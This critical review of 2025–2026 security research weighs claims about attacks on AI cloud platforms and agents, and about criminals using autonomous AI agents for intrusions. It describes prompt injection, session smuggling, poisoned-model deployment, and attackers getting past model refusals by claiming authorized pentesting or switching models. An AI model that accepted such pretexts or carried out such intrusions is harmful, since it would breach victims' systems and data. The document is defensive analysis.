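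An attacker needs only a Hugging Face account and a victim who deploys the model. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to reusable names. They report no criminal use of the method. They informed Google in February 2025, and it now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment. Saraf and Balassiano also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but they describe no fix by either company and wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed.

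Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, which The Hacker News (2024) covered that November, had already described two flaws in Vertex AI. The first let anyone with permission to create a custom training job run code under a Google-managed identity with far wider powers, including access to all the data storage in the customer's project. The second let the researchers use a poisoned model running in their test project to copy every other deployed model, including the adapters, which are files holding the extra weights a company gets by training a general model on its own data.

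The second attack works only if someone in the victim's organization deploys the poisoned model. Unit 42 demonstrated the theft only in its own project and reports no real victims. Google fixed both flaws, but Unit 42 later found other weaknesses in the same service.

In 2026, Unit 42's *Double Agents* reported that an agent on Google's Vertex AI had a default identity that could read all the cloud storage in the customer's project. The researchers deployed an agent designed to expose its own credentials, so a real attacker would have to get a malicious agent deployed or compromise an existing one. The credentials also gave access to private repositories containing Google's software. Google confirmed that the identity could not alter its production software, revised its documentation and advised customers to substitute an account with narrower permissions.

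Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle*, from June 2026, describes an attack that needed no access to the victim's project. Google's software development kit for Vertex AI uploaded models to a storage location with a predictable name and did not check who owned it. An attacker could claim that name first, then replace the customer's uploaded model with a malicious one in the roughly 2.5 seconds before Google's system read it. The attack worked only if the customer relied on the default location and that location did not already exist in the region.

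Unit 42 reported the flaw on March 5, 2026, and Google gave it the highest severity rating. By April 15, Google had made the name unpredictable and added an ownership check. Google's response is the best outside confirmation in these studies that an attack was serious.

### Are these ordinary software faults?

Much of this looks like ordinary software security applied to AI products. Missing access checks, excessive default permissions and the reuse of abandoned names caused security problems before LLMs existed. Unit 42 partly agrees, calling the first ModeLeak flaw "a classic privilege escalation".

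Some of these attacks would still work if an ordinary program replaced the model. The attacks on model hosting deliver malicious code or misuse permissions, so they do not depend on the model's ability to understand language. The customer who read another person's transactions could have done the same through a badly built web form. But agent session smuggling and the poisoned social media posts work only against a system that may treat the text it reads as instructions.

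There are good reasons to think agents make these attacks worse. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input, by keeping commands and data strictly separate. LLMs have no equally reliable way to separate the two. The attacker can also leave the details to the model, as the backdoor test showed, and a malicious agent can change its approach when a request fails.

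Unit 42 has not measured how much worse agents make these flaws, which would require testing the same faulty tools with and without an agent. Promptfoo's *MCP Server-Side Injection*, a summary by a company that makes AI testing tools, cites attack success rates 23% to 41% higher with MCP than with other ways of connecting tools. That supports the argument that agents make the flaws worse, but the research covered only three models, all now old, and did not cover agents that don't use MCP.

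### How well the defenses fit the tests

Unit 42 recommends five defenses for the investment assistant: stricter instructions for the agents, content filters, checks on the input to tools, scans of the tools for flaws, and tighter isolation of the tool that runs code. It lists stricter instructions and content filters against eight of the nine attacks, and each of the other three defenses against only two. It doesn't report repeating the attacks with any of these defenses in place.

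Unit 42 says advanced injections could still get past stricter instructions, so it also recommends content filters and promotes Palo Alto Networks' own product. However, filters varied widely in its earlier comparison of three platforms. Unit 42 lists neither measure as a defense against a customer who asks for someone else's transaction by number, because the request looks innocent, so the developer has to fix the tool.

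The tests better support defenses that limit what an attacker can do after fooling the model. If the web reader cannot reach the internal network, planted text cannot use it to get there, however persuasive the text is. Developers who tie their software to one exact version of a model will not automatically receive a model that a stranger uploads under the same name. Neither measure requires a special AI security product.

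Unit 42 considers human approval the most effective defense against session smuggling, provided that the request reaches the user through a separate channel that the model cannot influence. Such approval could have let the user stop the purchase of the 10 shares. It would probably not have stopped the leak of the conversation, which happened through ordinary answers to ordinary-looking questions. Unit 42 suggests guarding against such leaks by automatically checking whether the other agent's requests still fit the original task, but it reports no test of how well this works.

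Unit 42's advice on coding assistants relies most heavily on programmers, whom it calls "the ultimate safeguard" and tells to review code before running it. This can be difficult, since the backdoor in Unit 42's own simulation looked like a routine part of the analysis. Running new code in an isolated environment without network access would have stopped the backdoor from fetching the attacker's commands, even if the programmer had missed it. Unit 42 recommends this kind of isolation for the investment assistant, but not for programmers who use coding assistants.

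## How attackers use AI, in Unit 42's cases and forecasts

Criminals exploited the popularity of AI before they made much use of the technology. The copycat chatbots that Unit 42 found in 2023 needed no AI, and the trick still works. Sophos, a competing security company, reviewed 86 cases from the year to June 2026 that its staff had tagged as involving AI. It confirmed only 34, and in nearly all of those the attackers used fake websites or software for products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot to spread malware.

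Some criminals use models sold or shared without safety rules. In November 2025 Unit 42 described WormGPT 4, which was sold by subscription, and KawaiiGPT, which was free to download. Both wrote phishing messages and simple attack code on request. The attackers in Unit 42's 2026 cases mostly used ordinary models, so these products seem more convenient than necessary.

AI also helps criminals impersonate people. A 2025 company announcement, *Unit 42 by Palo Alto Networks Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework*, reports that North Korean IT workers use real-time deepfakes to get remote jobs, and that the group Muddled Libra has imitated employees' voices and faces to fool help desks. When Unit 42 tested how hard it is to make a deepfake for video interviews, a researcher with no experience of image manipulation created a live false face in about 70 minutes on an old consumer computer. The test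 did not measure how many applicants use the method.

In December 2024 Unit 42 reported an experiment in which an LLM rewrote malicious JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, in small steps that preserved what the code did. This changed the verdict of the company's own detector from malicious to harmless 88% of the time. The method used the detector's score to choose each change, and few criminals could get that score from a private detector. After the team retrained the detector on the rewritten scripts, it caught 10% more real-world malicious scripts. Defenders can therefore use the same technique to generate training examples easily, much like the imitation malware of the 2024 study.

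### How fast attackers are

Unit 42's annual incident response reports measure the time from an attacker's first entry to exfiltration, the removal of data from the victim's network. In the 2025 report, the median was about two days, and the fastest quarter of cases took less than five hours. Digitalisation World's *Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) summarizes the next edition, which covers more than 750 incidents in 50 countries, and reports that the time fell from five hours to about 72 minutes. Five hours was the previous year's figure for the fastest quarter, so the 72 minutes almost certainly describes the fastest quarter too, rather than a typical attack.

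Digitalisation World adds only that AI may be contributing to the change. Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks*, an article about the 2026 report, goes further and credits AI with shortening attacks from days to hours. Supporting that claim would require comparing attacks with and without AI, because attackers could also have become faster by buying stolen passwords, or the mix of customers who called for help could have changed.

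Unit 42 made its largest speed claim in the 2025 announcement, "a 100x increase in speed, powered entirely by AI". It had simulated a ransomware attack that used AI at every stage and reached exfiltration in 25 minutes. It compared this with the two-day median from real incidents, which is about 115 times as long. But real attackers may spend much of those two days waiting, for instance until the victim's staff go home. Compared with the five-hour figure, the simulation was only 12 times as fast, and compared with the 72 minutes, about three times. A fair test would time people attacking the same simulated network with and without AI.

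### An agent that broke into nothing

Unit 42 published the best documented of the 2026 cases in July. The evidence came from files that the attacker's own agent exposed by accident. After a command to start a file server, the agent put its operator's whole working directory on the internet, including session logs, scripts and target lists.

The operator, a Chinese speaker based in Zhuhai, ran a DeepSeek model through an open-source agent framework called Hermes Agent and sent it orders over Telegram. In the one autonomous session that Unit 42 recovered, from May 7, the agent looked for servers running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84, one of which ran a vulnerable version, but that server lacked a setting the attack depended on.

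The agent then gave up on Langflow. It compared 10 product families by number of exposed systems, searched for published attack code and settled on n8n, a popular tool for automating office work. An internet search service listed 25,209 n8n systems in China. The agent sampled about 100 of them, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The attack failed on all three because it needed a form open to the public. A scan of more than 50 others found no such form either, and the recovered log ends there.

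All the confirmed damage came from the operator's manual work, which included stealing data from three organizations and running commands on 11 servers for data analysis. Unit 42 counts more than 460 attempted targets, but that total mixes manual and autonomous attempts, so it can't be used to calculate the agent's failure rate. The operator had deleted a list of further targets.

Some coverage was less precise than Unit 42's own account. IT Brew reported only three confirmed successes, leaving out the 11 servers. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, from UT Austin's RSOC, a university security center, states that the operator sent one instruction and "walked away". Unit 42 wrote more cautiously that it could not recover any further input from the operator.

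Unit 42 argues that the case matters for "the trajectory rather than the outcome". The agent chose a target, recognized a dead end and moved to a better target without known human help, and Unit 42 considers the margin of failure narrow because only the victims' settings stopped it. The point about the agent's progress is fair, but the claim of a narrow margin is weaker, since an attack that works only on unusually configured systems will fail most of the time whoever runs it. Unit 42 also writes that the agent did hundreds of hours of targeting work in minutes. That is hard to reconcile with a check of about 40 servers, much of which the operator's own scanning scripts could have automated.

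The case offers some evidence about guardrails, though one session can't establish a trend. The operator barely used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and left only indirect signs of using OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. The operator relied on DeepSeek instead. Refusals by one company may slow attackers, but they do little to stop those who can switch to a more permissive model.

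### The cases of autumn 2026

In several of the later cases, Unit 42 had no agent logs and inferred the use of AI from what the attackers left behind. A September report covers two campaigns in Latin America. The first targeted a Mexican transportation organization and government bodies in Mexico and Ecuador. The intruders repeatedly failed to copy password data and ran numbered scripts until they got around the problem. Their server also hosted NextChat, an interface for talking to several LLMs. The second campaign targeted Brazilian financial companies. The attackers tried nine versions of a tunneling program within two hours, and their server held attack scripts with words such as "creative" and "careful" in the file names.

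The chat interface is decent evidence of AI use in the Mexican case, and two other security companies, Gambit and CloudSEK, had reported that the attackers used Claude and GPT-4.1. The file names are much weaker evidence, because people also number their failed attempts. Unit 42 writes that the exposed server revealed the attackers' prompt history, but it quotes no prompts and bases its argument on signs of trial and error. Nothing in either campaign shows an AI acting alone. The Mexican intruders got the password database, but Unit 42 doesn't report whether the ninth version of the Brazilian tool worked.

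*AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (Porat and Fakterman, October 2026) has somewhat better evidence. It covers spying between October 2025 and April 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Government Linux Servers Targeted With SysGoRAT and Suspected AI-Generated Scripts* (2026), several scripts contained conversational notes explaining the code to whoever had asked for it. Unit 42 concluded that either someone had pasted the code from a chatbot or an agent had deployed it, which leaves open how much the AI did beyond writing code. The spies kept lasting access to the servers and gathered passwords, but The Hacker News says only that they tried to steal databases and government mailboxes.

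Later in October, Unit 42's *Next Exploit Opportunities* (2026) described a criminal who got around AI safety controls and used AI to help plan and carry out password theft, telephone fraud and database theft. It did not claim that the AI acted autonomously.

#### The 10-hour intrusion

*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes an extortion case in which the attacker used AI agents. After the attacker got in through a public web service, the agents mapped the company's internal systems, searched its code for passwords and used what they found to take administrator credentials and cloud keys. They also ran further work on the victim's AI services, at the victim's expense. A rule requiring approval for changes to important code blocked an attempt to plant backdoors. At the end, the attacker had an agent write an 80-page report on the company's weaknesses.

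Unit 42 explains in a caption that the human attacker set the objectives and made the consequential decisions, although its article opens by stating that the attacker used AI to breach the network "autonomously". Sanchit Vir Gogia, an outside analyst quoted in eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026), also called it a human-directed intrusion with delegated tactical work. The attacker claimed during ransom negotiations to have used frontier models, the most capable available, but had a reason to sound formidable. Unit 42 itself found traces of AI use, including parallel calls to several AI agents and structured notes passed between them.

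Accounts of the case also differ on what the number 50 refers to. Kapko (2026), in *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, reported after a press briefing in late August that the attacker had exploited 50 applications and other weaknesses. The written account, published a week after the briefing, refers to more than 50 techniques from the MITRE ATT&CK catalog and gives no number of applications. The written account is preferable because it is more specific. It is also less dramatic, since the catalog includes ordinary steps such as logging in with a stolen password.

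Unit 42's Sam Rubin estimates that people would have needed at least 10 days, while the estimate in the article is around two weeks. Both are the judgments of experienced investigators, but nobody timed a human team on the same network.

#### Cairn

*Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (November 2026) provides the strongest evidence for Unit 42's argument about where attackers' use of AI is heading. Attackers had adapted Cairn, an open-source framework for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points). Cairn gives a model a goal and runs it in a loop. Each time, the model reviews the facts established so far, chooses one action and carries it out, and the framework records the result as a new fact.

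*Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organizations in August and September 2026, and obtained access or data at 10 of them. They often typed little more than a web domain and a one-line goal. Operations lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. Thirteen ran on GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, and the other twelve on two DeepSeek models. The attackers told the models that the work was authorized security testing, and none of the models refused.

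The framework's logs recorded access to more than a million members' records at a US teachers' union. At an industry standards body, the operation produced dozens of working passwords and overwrote a document in a live ballot. The attackers also created new administrator accounts at a semiconductor company and exposed about 500 user records from a program connected with defense policy. By contrast, the Hermes Agent session from May had compromised nothing, though the two cases involved different software and probably different people.

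Humans still chose the targets, customized the framework and switched to a stronger DeepSeek model to retry targets where earlier attempts had failed. For one semiconductor supplier, they also provided network addresses and shared passwords collected beforehand. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) notes that the researchers could not link every operation to a specific target, so 10 out of 19 is only a rough success rate. That figure also combines very different outcomes, from a registration page left open to administrator control.

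Unit 42 attributes the campaign to Chinese intelligence collection with moderate confidence and believes that one person or a small team ran it. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, such as poor passwords, missing access checks and old unpatched flaws, so Unit 42 concludes that AI increased the volume and coverage of the attacks but not their complexity. *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries* (Jones, 2026) quotes Andy Piazza, Unit 42's senior director of threat intelligence, as saying that automation lets attackers "hit more targets faster". This puts small organizations at greater risk, because they used to benefit from attackers' limited time.

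In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) reported further campaigns later that month. These agents also used standard tools, and they left distinctive traces that could help defenders recognize them.

### Has the balance shifted?

Unit 42 warned at the August briefing that AI had shifted the balance of power from defenders to attackers, Kapko reported. Rubin called it "a generational shift in cybersecurity". In *Frontier AI tipping the scales toward cyber adversaries*, Jones (2026) summarized the warning as attacks accelerating beyond what modern defenses can handle.

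That same week Unit 42 published a calmer assessment, *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, from programs that query an LLM while running to ordinary malware with "ChatGPT" in the file name. Only 12 had appeared on customers' computers, and Palo Alto Networks' existing tools detected all of them. The rest were mostly demonstrations, security tests and fake AI products. Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how people write malware but not how it behaves when it runs.

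The review deserves less confidence than its title suggests. Its data from customers' computers ends in June 2025, 14 months before it was published in August 2026. The researchers also built the collection from samples that somebody had already identified, so it would not include any AI-written malware that nobody had noticed. The count of 12 also overstates the role of AI. One sample qualified because it arrived alongside AI-themed lures, and most of the others were versions of a single ransomware program, FunkSec (seven according to the text, eight according to the list of samples).

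The two August statements can both be true because an attack can move faster than the people responding to it without using new malware. The review counts malicious files, but the agents in the 10-hour intrusion worked largely with stolen passwords and the victim's own systems, activity that a malware scanner has little chance of catching.

The briefing is harder to reconcile with what Unit 42's own staff had said shortly before. In *AI, Automation and Attacks*, written between the February incident report and the end of July, Piazza said that the team had seen no "meaningful shift in capabilities" and that media coverage made AI-enabled attacks look more common than they were. Unit 42 advised that defenders could manage with existing processes and controls. The briefing's main new evidence was one intrusion still under investigation and the company's private tests of frontier models. Sherrod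 DeGrippo, Unit 42's vice president of threat intelligence, was more restrained than the headline when she told reporters that attackers were using AI "piece by piece" and that fully agentic attacks were still to come.

Rubin also presented the intrusion as a forecast coming true. Kapko writes that in April Unit 42 had expected attackers to have capabilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos within a year, although the company had also given a figure of about six months. The cases so far don't settle whether the forecast was right on either timeline. The Cairn attackers used openly available Chinese models on familiar weaknesses, and the 10-hour intruder needed no previously unknown software flaw. Both cases show that models weaker than Mythos can already do damage, but the forecast was about attackers gaining capabilities like those of Mythos.

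Other security companies' findings for the first half of 2026 mostly supported the calmer view. ESET found that malware which uses AI while running was still rare, and thought that LLM guardrails were probably slowing its adoption. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* found that attackers relied on familiar techniques in phishing and malware delivery. Both assessments predate the Cairn campaign. By November 16, Google's assessment had changed too. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in the subtitle of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that agentic threat activity "crosses a significant threshold". Google also sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it has its own evidence about attackers from the misuse of its Gemini models.
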